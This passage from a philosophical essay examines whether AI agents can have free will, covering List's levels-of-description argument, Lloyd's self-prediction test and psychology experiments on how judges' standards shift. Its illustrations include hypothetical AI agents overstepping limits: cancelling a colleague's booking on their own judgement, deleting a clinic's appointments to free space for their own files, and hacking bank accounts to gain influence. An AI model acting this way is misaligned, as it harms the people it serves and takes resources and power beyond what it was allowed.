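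With the probabilities used earlier for the booking agent, a draw of 0.55 makes the next word "cancel" and a draw of 0.7 makes it "ask". Only the draw differs, and it does not depend on the calendar, the manager's request or anything else the model represents. If the calendar had shown a team using the room, the probability of "cancel" might have been 0.01 instead of 0.6, and that change would depend on what the model represents. So if the agent has any control over what it does, that control comes from how the probabilities depend on its situation, and that part of the process is deterministic. Sampling makes a second outcome possible but gives the agent no control over which one occurs. Rehak is therefore right that built-in randomness gives a system no agency, and it follows that turning the randomness off does not reduce whatever agency the system has.

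### Two levels of description

A judge who requires alternative possibilities must still explain in what sense the agent could have asked instead, if the weights, the text and the drawn number fix the next word. List's answer relies on the level of description, which can range from logic gates up to goals and choices. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2012) develops this answer for humans in a deterministic world, but a very small system can show how it works.

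Suppose a system starts in one of two fine-grained states, *a* or *b*. State *a* always leads to *x*, and *b* always leads to *y*. List calls a system deterministic if any two of its possible histories that agree up to some time also agree from then on. This system is deterministic because its only possible histories, *a–x* and *b–y*, differ from the start.

The same system can be described more coarsely, so that *a* and *b* count as one state, *A*, while *x* and *y* remain distinct as *X* and *Y*. The two histories, *A–X* and *A–Y*, now start in the same state and then diverge, so by the same definition the system is indeterministic at this level. The coarse state still depends entirely on the fine one, because it cannot change unless the fine state changes. Philosophers call this supervenience. The histories branch because more than one fine state can realise the same coarse state.

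For the booking agent, the fine-grained state includes the weights, the exact text and the random numbers. The coarse state might be that it has the goal of getting a room and represents the conflicting booking as abandoned. Two equally polite wordings of the manager's request might both produce this coarse state, yet one might lead to "cancel" and the other to "ask". Both actions are then possible given the coarse state. List holds that the coarse state is the one that matters when we ask what an agent can do, because our best explanations of action refer to beliefs, goals and options. He therefore rejects what he calls the linking assumption, that if only one future is physically possible, the agent can take only one action.

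Branching of this kind also occurs in things that make no choices. A tossed coin, described only as "in the air", has two possible next states. List would agree, because he distinguishes the indeterminism of chance from the indeterminism of options. With options, a theory specifies what an agent could pick and separately what it will pick, and the agent often has good reasons for its pick. Whether an AI system has options depends on whether the best explanation of its behaviour includes them. The toy system shows only that deterministic hardware doesn't rule them out.

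One objection is that the openness is only ignorance. Anyone who knows that the system started in *a* knows that *x* will follow, and the coarse description leaves this information out. List replies that the objection repeats something he already accepts, that the system is deterministic at the fine level. Indeterminism at the coarse level means only that the coarse state does not fix what comes next, which is still true. He adds that scientists treat as real whatever their best theories require, unless it conflicts with more fundamental commitments. Unemployment is real although it does not appear in quantum mechanics, and he thinks an agent's options are real in the same way. Finally, he replies that there may be no bottom level. He and Marcus Pivato showed that a world with endlessly many levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent. This reply helps little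 with a computer, because its engineers know exactly which lower level fixes the output.

Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, supports the objection with a similar two-state example. Afia wants to drink some water. Two physical states could realise her desire, but only one leads her to get up. If we later learn that she got up, we can work out which state she was in, because each state has only one future. Menges thinks it is then natural to say that there was nothing Afia could have done to stay seated, even though her desire was consistent with doing so. He concludes that in one everyday sense of "can", physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise.

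Menges considers the complaint that science is nowhere near knowing Afia's physical state. This complaint doesn't apply to an AI agent, because an engineer can run the agent again from the same state if the office kept the text, the weights and the random numbers. Apart from small hardware differences, the agent will cancel the booking every time.

*No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) connects the difficulty to van Inwagen's Consequence Argument, in which the past and the laws of nature are fixed. To get a second possible future, List has to let one or the other vary. In the toy system, *y* could have followed only if the past had contained *b*. Traditional compatibilists openly say that acting otherwise would have required a different past or different laws, and many philosophers find that hard to believe. According to this criticism, List concedes the same thing without saying so. In *Free will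 as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) uses a probabilistic model to try to derive the impossibility of doing otherwise from physical determinism, using only assumptions List is committed to. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) treats List's view, along with Dennett's, as an attempt to save free will by redefining it. This would be a serious criticism of List, because he rejects older compatibilist readings of "could have done otherwise" as watered down.

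List does have support on the central point. *The Generative Programs Framework* (2023) argues that, as far as physics is concerned, holding only the agent's coarse state fixed is no less correct than holding the microstate fixed. What to hold fixed seems to depend on what one wants to know. Someone debugging the booking agent keeps the exact text and learns that the agent could not have done anything else given that text. Someone who wants to know whether it usually asks before cancelling will vary the wording, and may find that it sometimes asks and sometimes doesn't. When people ask whether a colleague could have acted differently, they usually mean something closer to the second question, which favours List.

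The dispute matters less for comparing machines with people, because neither side's reasoning depends on whether the fine-grained states are those of neurons or logic gates. If physics is deterministic, a judge who rejects List's argument and still requires alternative possibilities must deny free will to Afia as well as to the machine.

### Prediction

Behaviour can be predictable in practice or only in principle. Practical predictability depends on what the predictor knows. *The Free Will Function* (2012) asks whether the planets had free will before Kepler wrote down his laws, and rejects practical predictability as too vague to be useful. It instead requires that a free action not follow inevitably from all the information available beforehand. On that definition a deterministic universe contains no free agents, so the objection from predictability is again the objection from determinism.

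In everyday life, being able to predict what people will do is hardly evidence that they didn't choose it. List dislikes alcoholic drinks, and his friends know what he will order, but he thinks the choice is still up to him. Lloyd used to spend a long time over the menu at one restaurant, feeling that anything was possible, while his wife knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* adds the toddler who is completely predictable because he answers "no" to everything, and who does so precisely to exercise free will. In the restaurant cases, the predictions succeed because the predictors know what the person prefers. If someone foresaw the cancelled booking because she knew that the agent wanted a room and would treat a departed colleague's booking as void, she would have evidence that the agent did choose.

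An agent that learns of a prediction can also act to make it false. *Free Will and Physics* describes a deterministic agent that almost always signs its name with its right hand but uses its left when someone challenges it, because it also has the goal of showing its independence. The paper concludes that such an agent "could do otherwise". But the challenge is a new input, and the example doesn't show that the agent could have used its left hand without it.

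Predicting someone's choice by simulating a copy of them is more unsettling. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine a cook, John, who chooses his breakfast from thousands of dishes and on some mornings makes a particular omelette in memory of his late wife. One evening, scientists scan his flat, including his brain, and have a computer locked in a safe simulate what will happen in the flat. The simulation shows John making the omelette. Krumm and Müller argue that his freedom cannot depend on whether the simulation finishes before or after breakfast.

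Whether John can count as the source of his choice depends on how the computer arrived at its answer. If it used an unrelated shortcut, he may rightly worry that his thoughts of his wife made no difference. If it had to go through steps corresponding to those thoughts, the safe contained a second representation of John, and he can still count as the source. Krumm and Müller call this "computational sourcehood". They conjecture that most computations have it, meaning that a machine able to reproduce the output of any program will typically do so by simulating the program step by step. The universal machines in standard textbooks work this way, but Krumm and Müller have not proved the conjecture.

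The straightforward way to predict exactly what a language model will do is to run the same model on the same input. If Krumm and Müller are right, such a prediction doesn't count against the model being an agent, because it contains the whole process that produces the behaviour. It isn't evidence of agency either, since we can predict a pocket calculator's output by running a second calculator.

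### Lloyd's Turing test for free will

Lloyd approaches prediction from the inside and asks what a system can know about its own decisions. He calls anything that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision a "decider", and for simplicity considers only yes-or-no decisions. His argument adapts Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem, which shows that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever finish. Suppose there were a program P that could foretell what any decider would answer to any question, including whether it would answer at all. Someone could then use P to build a contrary decider, G:

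1. G receives the description of some decider.
2. It runs P to find out what that decider would answer if given its own description.
3. If P foretells "yes", G answers "no". Otherwise G answers "yes".

When G is given its own description, it answers "no" if P predicts that it will answer "yes", and "yes" if P predicts anything else. P is wrong about G either way, so no such program can exist.

Real deciders have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers the case in which silence at the deadline counts as "no". Prediction is then always possible, because one can run the decider until its time is up. But if some general method always gave its prediction within the deadline, G could use it, still answer in time, and contradict it as before. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider itself. The same holds for a decider that simulates itself to foresee its decisions, so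 it cannot in general learn what it will decide faster than by deciding. The proof rules out only a method that works quickly for every decision, so a particular decision may still be easy to foresee, as Lloyd's choice of lunch was for his wife.

In the test, a decider puts four questions to itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by recursive reasoning, that is, by a process that a digital computer could in principle simulate?
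3. Can I model and simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider that truthfully answers "yes" to the first three questions and "no" to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. According to Lloyd, one that answers "yes" to all four is lying, because his results show that it cannot foresee its own decisions.

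A thermostat makes decisions but does not meet Lloyd's criteria for free will, since it has only two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", and cannot model itself. A phone's operating system decides which apps run and when to interrupt them, allocates memory to them and to itself, and can simulate other computers. It also cannot determine what its algorithms will decide without running them. Lloyd writes that it "seems to possess all the criteria required for free will", although it need not be conscious.

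That remark goes further than Lloyd's own account of the test, which is meant to let a decider check its own sense of free will, not to let others find out whether it has free will. He leaves it to compatibilists to see the results as justifying a central feature of free will, and to incompatibilists to see them as explaining an illusion. Stephen Wolfram had traced the apparent freedom of the will to computations that nobody can shortcut, and Bringsjord objected that a will can appear free without being free. Krumm and Müller agree with Bringsjord and think that Lloyd's argument has the same limitation.

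They seem to be right. A program that works out the trillionth digit of pi cannot report the digit before doing the work, and nobody thinks it chose the digit. Even as an explanation of why systems feel free, Lloyd's argument applies only to those with beliefs about themselves, and an operating system probably has none. The test also depends on honest answers, and Lloyd acknowledges that a very simple device wired to answer "yes, yes, yes, no" would pass. A pass is therefore not evidence of free will for someone judging an AI system from outside.

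### Programming

AI systems do differ from humans in that people programmed them. Genes and upbringing shape a person, but nobody wrote her genes to serve a purpose. This difference concerns where the behaviour came from, not whether it is computed. The simulation of John in the safe is entirely computation, yet his attachment to his wife came from his life rather than from a programmer. A judge who objects to the designer is relying on the conditions about origins and faces the puzzles that Mele and Pereboom raise.

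"Programmed" also suggests a more detailed plan than language models have. A thermostat turns on the heating by a rule somebody chose, whereas nobody planned the cancelled booking. A tendency to clear obstacles may be a by-product of training that developers first notice in a log. Rehak would still call this a result of design decisions, and in a causal sense it is. But a school's decisions also affect what its former pupils do, and we don't conclude from this that the pupils never act.

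Like the two philosophers at Sharif University, Rehak also worries that talk of machine agency shields the organisations behind these systems from responsibility. But an employer can be held responsible for what an employee chooses to do, so it should be possible to hold a company responsible without first showing that its software made no choices.

### Chess computers, thermostats and the judge's knowledge

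If computation doesn't exclude choice, a judge needs some other way to avoid attributing free will to every device. List's threshold is meant to do this by requiring that talk of choices explain the system clearly better than a description without it. A thermostat doesn't meet the threshold, because the rule "heating on below 19 degrees" describes its behaviour completely, and in fewer words than saying that it believes the room is too cold, desires 19 degrees and chooses to turn on the heating.

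List excludes the chess computer by the same reasoning, but his case is weaker there than it is for the thermostat. Written out as a table, his plain rule from each position to the next would need far more rows than anyone could list. The short way to state the rule is that the next position results from the move with the highest score, but this again refers to options and their evaluation. List concedes that someone who needs the computer's scoring function to define the rule has arguably not eliminated the language of choice. Orseau and colleagues, whom he cites, have compared the two kinds of explanation formally.

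At the other end of the scale, List says that if an AI system is so complex that explanations without intentions are "practically infeasible", ascribing free will to it is as warranted as ascribing it to humans. But an explanation can be infeasible for one person and feasible for another. The office manager can explain the cancelled booking only by the agent's goal. Suppose that next year an engineer traces the cancellation to a few components inside the model and can predict from them what the agent will do in any office, without mentioning goals. By List's threshold, the manager may have been justified in ascribing free will and the engineer is not, although the agent hasn't changed. A developer could also help a system meet the threshold by keeping its workings hard to understand.

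Humans face the same threat in principle. List accepts that he would have to give up his case for human free will if new science showed that the best explanations of behaviour do not need to refer to choices.

Complexity alone does not meet List's threshold, which requires that explaining a system by its goals works. Nobody can calculate a storm molecule by molecule, but storms are excluded because ascribing goals to them does not help to forecast them. The verdict on the booking agent still depends on which other explanations the judge has.

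List's realism offers an answer by treating the need for an intentional explanation only as evidence of agency. A system that was an agent before its mechanism became known is still one afterwards. If the manager and the engineer disagree about whether it is an agent, at least one of them is wrong. But this makes the judge's position less secure, because an explanation no one has found yet could undercut her evidence. People also tend to think less of a machine's abilities once they understand them, so a judge who changes her mind after reading the engineer's report should check that the evidence, and not this tendency, changed it.

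Intentional explanations may be useful even to someone with unlimited computing power. List gives the example of a passenger who asks one taxi driver for Victoria Station and, the next day, another for King's Cross, and arrives at the right station both times. A complete physical account of the two journeys would predict both arrivals, but it would not show what they have in common, which is that each driver understood where the passenger wanted to go and acted on it. List claims only that this would be extremely hard, and perhaps impossible in practice, to state in physical terms. But an engineer who could calculate every output of the booking agent, for every calendar and every wording, would have only a huge set of outputs until she looked for regularities in it. If the outputs converge on getting a room by whatever route is open, she has confirmed the goal the manager attributed to the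 agent, and if they don't, the manager was wrong.

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) counts behaviour as action if it has both a mechanical explanation and a reasonable explanation in terms of the agent's reasons, so the two kinds of explanation don't compete. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only a mechanical explanation. Holding your breath to stop the hiccups also has neurological causes, but you do it for a reason.

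Hooker imagines a household robot whose owner knows its program thoroughly and could deduce its behaviour in any situation, given enough time and computing power. One day it leaves the dishes unwashed. When the owner asks why, the robot explains that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic advised it to avoid water until it has a rustproof coating. Hooker argues that an owner who can routinely deal with the robot in this way can rationally regard it as an agent. He contrasts this view with Dennett's, which he reads as making a machine a candidate for agency only when its behaviour becomes too complex to explain mechanically. On Hooker's view, the engineer's discovery does not count against the booking agent's agency, because its behaviour was always going to have a mechanical explanation.

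One difficulty with this approach is that a program could produce a plausible excuse unrelated to what it did. If the robot still avoids the dishes after the mechanic has applied the coating, rust was probably not the reason. Hooker also accepts that agents in this sense may be unable to do otherwise, so the robot could be an agent without having free will as List defines it. Finally, Hooker holds that unethical behaviour is not action, because the reasons behind it are incoherent. Most people would say that a swindler acts, and a judge can adopt the double explanation without accepting Hooker's claim about unethical behaviour.

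The judge's own attitude still matters to some extent. Hooker asks whether an owner who can rationally regard the robot as an agent must do so, and answers that people who choose to interact with machines as agents are committed to regarding them as agents. An owner who has always treated the robot as an appliance has made no such commitment.

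## How judges' standards move when the question is asked

Two people who know the same facts about the booking agent may still answer differently because they were asked in different ways. In psychological experiments, judgements shift with what people have just read, which other cases they have seen, how the experimenter words the question and whether the story involves harm. If verdicts on AI systems shift in the same way, a judge could say "yes" today and "no" next month even though neither the system nor her information about it has changed.

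A judge's verdict may shift because she changed her standard, either its conditions or its threshold, or because she understood the case differently and applied the same standard to it. These explanations are hard to tell apart, partly because most of the experiments compare groups who answered different versions of a question. These comparisons show that the average answer depends on the version, but they don't follow one person's standard as it changes.

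### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI research, observed in her 2004 book *Machines Who Think* that once a program solves a problem, people no longer count solving it as evidence of intelligence. This pattern is known as the AI effect. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that people regard a system as "just computation" once they understand it. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Critics argued afterward that it had relied on brute force and did not really understand the game.

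McCorduck and Brooks describe different triggers. McCorduck's observation would fit an office manager who hears that AI agents now book rooms everywhere and so might come to think that booking a room takes no agency. Brooks's would fit an engineer who traces the cancelled booking to a few components inside the model and then stops calling it a choice.

Neither observation is strong evidence that anyone's standard moved. The people who once thought chess required intelligence may not be the same people who said Deep Blue lacked it. A critic might also have assumed that a program could win at chess only by understanding the game, then learned that Deep Blue won by searching through huge numbers of positions. That critic would have kept understanding as the standard and concluded that Deep Blue didn't meet it. Both observations are also about intelligence, and a judge can call a system intelligent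 without thinking it has free will.

Santoro and Monin (2023), in *The AI Effect*, tested the idea in five studies with 5,111 participants. They listed 20 human attributes, ten they expected people to see as shared with AI (including using language, using logic and remembering things) and ten they expected people to see as distinctively human (including having a personality, being moral, holding beliefs and having desires). About 200 people rated how capable humans and AI are of each. These people rated humans higher on all 20, by a small margin on the shared attributes and a large one on the distinctive ones.

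*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main experiment, in which about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. People who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than people who read about trees. Later studies addressed other explanations, such as participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effect also appeared when the researchers merely mentioned that AI was advancing.

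Ratings of the shared attributes did not fall, although Santoro and Monin had predicted they would. McCorduck's observation suggests the same prediction, because people who discount whatever machines have mastered should start to say that logic matters less. The experiments therefore support only the part of the traditional story in which people put more weight on what machines seem to lack.

The participants rated attributes that could serve as conditions, so the result looks more like a change in conditions than in threshold. The experiment could not have detected a change in threshold, because nobody had to decide, after reading the article, whether a particular system had beliefs or a personality. But participants were asked what is essential to being human, and someone can think love more essential to humanity without requiring it of an agent, so applying the result to judgements of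 agency is an inference. That inference is most plausible for beliefs and desires, because List's first condition for free will requires both. A judge who has come to think of beliefs as a mark of humanity might no longer accept List's modest definition of a belief as just a representation of how things are, and might look for a state that involves feeling.

Santoro and Monin explain the effect with social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with others. Humans used to contrast themselves with animals by pointing to language and reason, but a machine that talks calls for a different contrast. In their summary of the work, they note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and they ask whether people who routinely use such tools still feel threatened. Monin told Simmons in 2023 that the effect was probably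 growing, but people may equally have got used to AI since then. Anyone repeating the experiment would also have to check whether people still think only humans have a sense of humour.

### When examples become common

A standard can also move when nothing threatens anyone's sense of being special. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout for some students, while for the others that share fell in steps to 6% after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became rare, the second group's concept of blue widened, and by the end they were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

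The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared when Levari and colleagues told students in advance that blue dots would become less common, and when they reduced the share suddenly. In a study with 91 students, they asked some to answer consistently, and asked others to do the same while offering $10 to the five most consistent. Both groups still widened their concept of blue. Another 84 students acted as an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed experiments. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, the students began to reject ambiguous ones, such as giving participants a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching.

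One study is closer to the situation with AI because it made the thing being judged more common instead of rarer. Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% for some of the study's 22 students, and those students became less likely to call a given dot blue. AI systems that make plans, use tools and recover from errors are much more common than they were a few years ago. If people's concept of an agent shifts in the same way, it should have narrowed, and someone who would have called Voyager an agent in 2023 might now call it a script.

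The same reasoning applies over a much shorter period. Suppose two auditors read the same log and have to say whether the booking agent chose to cancel. One has spent the week reading logs of spreadsheet macros, and the other reading logs of research agents that draw up their own plans. Levari's results predict that the first auditor is more likely to say "yes".

Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss a possible explanation called range–frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item partly by where it lies between the most extreme items they have encountered and partly by how it ranks among the rest. The booking agent ranks high among macros and low among research agents. They also cite a later experiment by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the category that was becoming rare also gained more extreme examples, so that the ambiguous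 items kept their relative position.

The effect may not be universal. Researchers found it when people judged the size of women's bodies but not men's, which suggests that social expectations affect whether it occurs. People also bring strong expectations to questions about machines, so their concept of an agent may not shift as easily as their concept of blue.

Much also depends on whether judges learn that they were wrong. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people. The researchers counted dots in the blue half of the colour range as blue, and cut their share from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in Levari's studies. When they were told after each answer whether it was correct, they called fewer of the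 ambiguous dots blue. Feedback can let people notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious.

Nobody can tell a judge after each case whether the system had free will, so her position resembles the version of the experiment without feedback, where concepts widen as examples become rare. Lyu and colleagues did not test what happens when examples become more common, so the evidence that concepts narrow in that case still comes mainly from a dot-judging task with 22 students.

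They also found that participants' ability to tell the two halves of the range apart hardly changed, while the point at which they began to say "blue" moved. This looks like a change in threshold, meaning how much evidence participants needed to call a dot blue, but it could also be a change in conditions, meaning how blue a dot had to be. These data cannot distinguish the two because, on a single scale from purple to blue, both changes lead to the same answers. In a study of AI agents, a researcher could ask the judge what was missing. An auditor who answers "it never questioned the task" has named a condition, whereas one who answers "I would want to see it do that again" is asking for more evidence.

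Both the AI effect and the effect Levari found would lead people to judge AI systems more strictly as the systems become more capable and more common, but for different reasons. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing participants many capable AI systems without comparing them with humans. If the participants' concept of an agent still narrowed, a threat to human identity would not be needed to explain it.

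### Abstract questions and particular cases

The wording of a question can change the answer even when the facts stay the same. *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (Nichols and Knobe, 2007) reported the contrast described earlier, in which people denied responsibility in a deterministic universe in general but assigned it to one man there. The participants, undergraduates at the University of Utah, all read about two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including John's decision to have French fries for lunch. In Universe B, human decisions are the one exception. Over 90% thought our universe is more like B.

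The two questions behind the contrast differ in more than abstractness. The abstract question is whether it is possible for a person in Universe A to be fully morally responsible. The concrete question is whether one man, Bill, is fully responsible for killing his family so that he can be with his secretary, and it comes with a much longer story. Nichols and Knobe therefore tried a one-sentence version in which Bill stabs his family, and asked whether it is possible that he is fully responsible. Half the participants said yes. The closest comparison is therefore between this 50% and the 14% who said responsibility was possible in the abstract case, which is still a large difference.

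To see whether emotion was the cause, Nichols and Knobe compared two cases. When the story was set in Universe A, a clear majority said a man who rapes a stranger could be fully responsible, but most said a man who cheats on his taxes could not. When it was set in Universe B, most people said both could be. Nichols and Knobe thought the most likely explanation was that people believe determinism rules out responsibility, and that a shocking crime interferes with how they apply this belief. They also considered the opposite, that people normally judge responsibility through their emotional reactions, so the answers about Bill show their real standard.

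Later research supports the difference better than it supports this explanation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the tendency to assign more responsibility in concrete cases as apparently robust, including across cultures. Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2018) also selected the paper for *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, a project in which 20 research teams in eight countries repeated 40 studies. About 70% of the studies replicated, though this figure describes the field rather than any one result. In *Moral responsibility and free will*, a meta-analysis of the available studies, Feltz and Cova (2014) concluded that beliefs in free will are "largely robust to emotional reactions".

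The judge's personality may matter too. The meta-analysis *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions* supports a link between extraversion and compatibilist judgements about free will. If that link extends to judgements about machines, a panel's verdict could depend on how extraverted its volunteers are.

For AI, an abstract question would be "Can a computer program have free will?" A concrete one would be "An AI agent deleted a clinic's appointments to free up space for its own files. Did it do so of its own free will?" If people judge machines as they judged Bill, they will say "yes" more often to the concrete question. Two surveys of the same people could then give opposite results on whether the public accepts free will in machines, depending on which question was asked.

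This prediction is based on judgements about humans and might not hold for AI systems. Participants who held Bill responsible had no doubt that he had a motive. Someone who doubts that a program can have free will may also doubt that it has motives, and a vivid story about a clinic might not remove this second doubt. Nichols and Knobe also asked about moral responsibility, and many people who would say that an AI agent made a choice would hesitate to say that it deserves blame.

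People seem to change their standard in these experiments, since they require freedom from earlier causes when they answer in the abstract and apparently don't require it of Bill. But if Nichols and Knobe's preferred explanation is correct, people keep the same standard throughout and fail to apply it when upset. The percentages are compatible with both explanations.

### Bypassing

Eddy Nahmias has argued, with Dylan Murray and others, that many people misunderstand what determinism means. In one of his early experiments, which Nichols and Knobe describe, participants read about a supercomputer that predicts future events from the state of the universe and the laws of nature. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it predicts that he will rob a bank, and he does so at the predicted time. 83% of participants said he was blameworthy. Results like this suggest that ordinary people see no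 conflict between determinism and responsibility, so Nahmias needed to explain why most people give the opposite answer when asked the question in the abstract.

Nahmias thinks they imagine earlier events going around a person's thoughts instead of through them, a mistake he calls "bypassing". If determinism is true, earlier events cause Jeremy's beliefs and desires, which cause him to rob the bank. People who make the mistake think the earlier events cause the robbery whatever Jeremy believes or wants. In his view, people rarely make this mistake about Bill because the story presents Bill's desire to be with his secretary as a cause of his killing his family.

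Nahmias and colleagues varied how they described the causes of decisions. In one version, earlier events cause a person's mental states, which completely cause her decisions. In the other, neural events completely cause her decisions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that a strong majority judged the people in the first version to be free and responsible, and that fewer than 20% did so for the second. The versions are equally deterministic, and anyone who thinks mental states are realised in the brain could accept both as descriptions of the same person.

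Two true descriptions of the booking agent differ in much the same way. One is that the agent found out that the organiser had left the company, treated the booking as abandoned and cancelled it to free the room. The other is that a program multiplied matrices, produced a probability for each token and drew one at random. If people respond to these as participants did to Nahmias's descriptions, most will say that the agent chose if they read only the first, and that it didn't if they read only the second. People who introduce a system as a program usually describe it in the second way.

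This comparison is only partly fair to the people who say no. Almost everyone agrees that people have beliefs as well as firing neurons, so a reader who concludes from a neural description that a person's beliefs make no difference has made a mistake. But whether an AI system has any beliefs is part of the dispute. Someone who hears "a program multiplied matrices" and denies that the agent chose may have misunderstood how computation works, or may have understood it and concluded that the system doesn't meet List's first condition. It can help to ask them whether the agent would still have cancelled the booking if the calendar had shown people using the room. If they think it would have, they are probably making the bypassing mistake. If they think it would have left the booking alone, but still deny that it chose, they object for some other reason.

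The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls bypassing perhaps the dominant current explanation, but it has met serious objections. David Rose and Shaun Nichols used a statistical method that compares possible causal orders, and found that the data fit better if people first decide that a person in a deterministic world isn't free and only then conclude that her thoughts make no difference. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues found that many participants never accept the deterministic story. Only 47% of those who read about concrete cases, and 32% of those who read about abstract ones, agreed that people in the story could not have acted otherwise. Participants seem to bring in their own conviction that human decisions are open. They might well assume the reverse about machines, that a program is rigidly determined, even if the experimenter tells them it contains a truly random component.

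If Nahmias is right, people in his experiment applied the same standard, with the same conditions and threshold, to what they took to be two different cases, one in which thoughts cause actions and one in which they don't. If Rose and Nichols are right, the wording directly affected participants' verdicts, which then shaped their answers about thoughts. Repeating the experiment with AI systems would show how much of the resistance to calling an AI system an agent depends on how the system is described, but it would not settle this disagreement.

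### The wish to punish

People may also ascribe free will to someone because they want to punish him. The psychologist Cory Clark and her colleagues argue that a crime often makes people want to punish the criminal before they have decided whether he acted freely, and that believing he did makes them more comfortable about punishing him.

*Are Morally Good Actions Ever Free?*, to which Clark contributed, found that judgements of free will in immoral acts depended mainly on participants' wish to punish, their moral outrage and how severe they thought the crime was. Participants also ascribed more free will to good acts than to neutral ones, and emotional responses such as the wish to reward similarly explained these judgements. People therefore seem to see more freedom in an act when they want to respond to it, whether with blame or praise.

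The strength of this effect is disputed. It fits poorly with Feltz and Cova's conclusion that emotional reactions have little influence on beliefs about free will. Findings of the reverse influence, of belief in free will on behaviour and blame, have also replicated poorly. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) point out that a project to repeat 100 prominent psychology findings failed to reproduce an influential experiment by Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler, which had linked disbelief in free will to worse behaviour. Monroe and colleagues ran four studies of their own and suggest that threatening people's belief in free will has little or no effect on how much they blame and punish, because people don't consult a general belief about free will when they judge a particular immoral act.

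Those failures do not refute Clark's claim, which concerns the causes of the belief rather than its effects. But they matter for anyone using opinion surveys about AI. If Monroe and colleagues are right, and if people judge machines as they judge each other, someone's answer to "Can AI have free will?" may be a poor predictor of what she will say when an AI agent causes her serious trouble.

Suppose the cancelled booking was for a job interview, and the candidate loses the job. The agent had no information about the interview, so it went through the same process as it would have if nobody had needed the room. Clark's account predicts that people will be more likely to say the agent chose freely if they know what happened to the candidate. Such a difference has a reasonable explanation when the agent is human, because a person who breaks a rule or harms someone often reveals more about her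 motives than a person who does what everybody does. But here the harm reveals nothing about the agent's motives, so an increase would suggest that people had lowered their threshold for calling a choice free because they were angry. The human experiments cannot distinguish a lower threshold from better evidence, because the acts they compare differ in many ways.

With AI, the wish to punish might also make people less likely to attribute free will. Few people think punishing a program would achieve much, and many would prefer to punish the company that sells it. Someone who is angry with the company may prefer to say the agent made no choice, so that the company can't shift the blame to it.

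### How much autonomy the story gives the AI

Experiments on how people judge harm caused by AI systems give more direct evidence, though they usually measure blame or causal responsibility rather than agency. Earlier findings vary with the setting. People blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved, but in a story about farming, they blamed a robot less than a human who made the same decision. One study found that people who see more of a mind in an AI system blame it more and hold the human involved less accountable.

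In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much the AI decides for itself. In their basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking into bank accounts. Fifty people from Britain and the United States rated the causal role and blame of both the system and the user from 0 to 100. The AI averaged 80.4 for causal role and 78.4 for blame, while the user averaged 42.2 and 45. Of the participants' explanations for their ratings, 26% mentioned intention or foresight, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned a broken norm.

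In a second study, Carro and Lagnado divided participants among three versions of the story. In the first, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking. The second repeats the basic story. In the third, the AI works out for itself that money would increase its influence on society, and decides to hack the accounts. The table gives the average ratings, with the AI's before the user's.

| Who decides | Causal role (AI / user) | Blame (AI / user) | Foreseeing the outcome (AI / user) |
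|---|---|---|---|
| User sets the goal and the means | 62.2 / 82.0 | 47.4 / 86.7 | 51.9 / 81.0 |
| User sets the goal, AI chooses the means | 79.5 / 50.9 | 73.7 / 49.7 | 68.9 / 42.3 |
| AI sets the goal and chooses the means | 78.1 / 48.0 | 73.2 / 49.4 | 69.3 / 41.3 |

(Carro and Lagnado recruited 159 people, but the sizes they give for the three groups add up to 162. A discrepancy of three would not explain differences this large.)

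The change between the first row and the second is consistent with a fixed standard, because the AI makes a decision in the second story that the user makes in the first. It is encouraging that people noticed the difference. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, where one human told another to do something harmful, people generally treated the one who carried it out as the cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that their participants focused on the user rather than the AI because they assumed the AI had little autonomy.

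Causal ratings did not differ significantly between the second and third rows, although the AI pursues the user's goal in the second and a goal it formed itself in the third. Philosophers who hold that a genuine agent must have its own goals would consider this the more important difference. The participants may not share that condition, or they may have thought the third system much more of an agent but no more the cause of the theft. We can't tell which from the ratings. The user's ratings are also a reason for some caution about the numbers. Participants gave the user nearly 50 out of 100 for blame in the third story, even though the user asks for nothing harmful and sets neither the goal nor the means.

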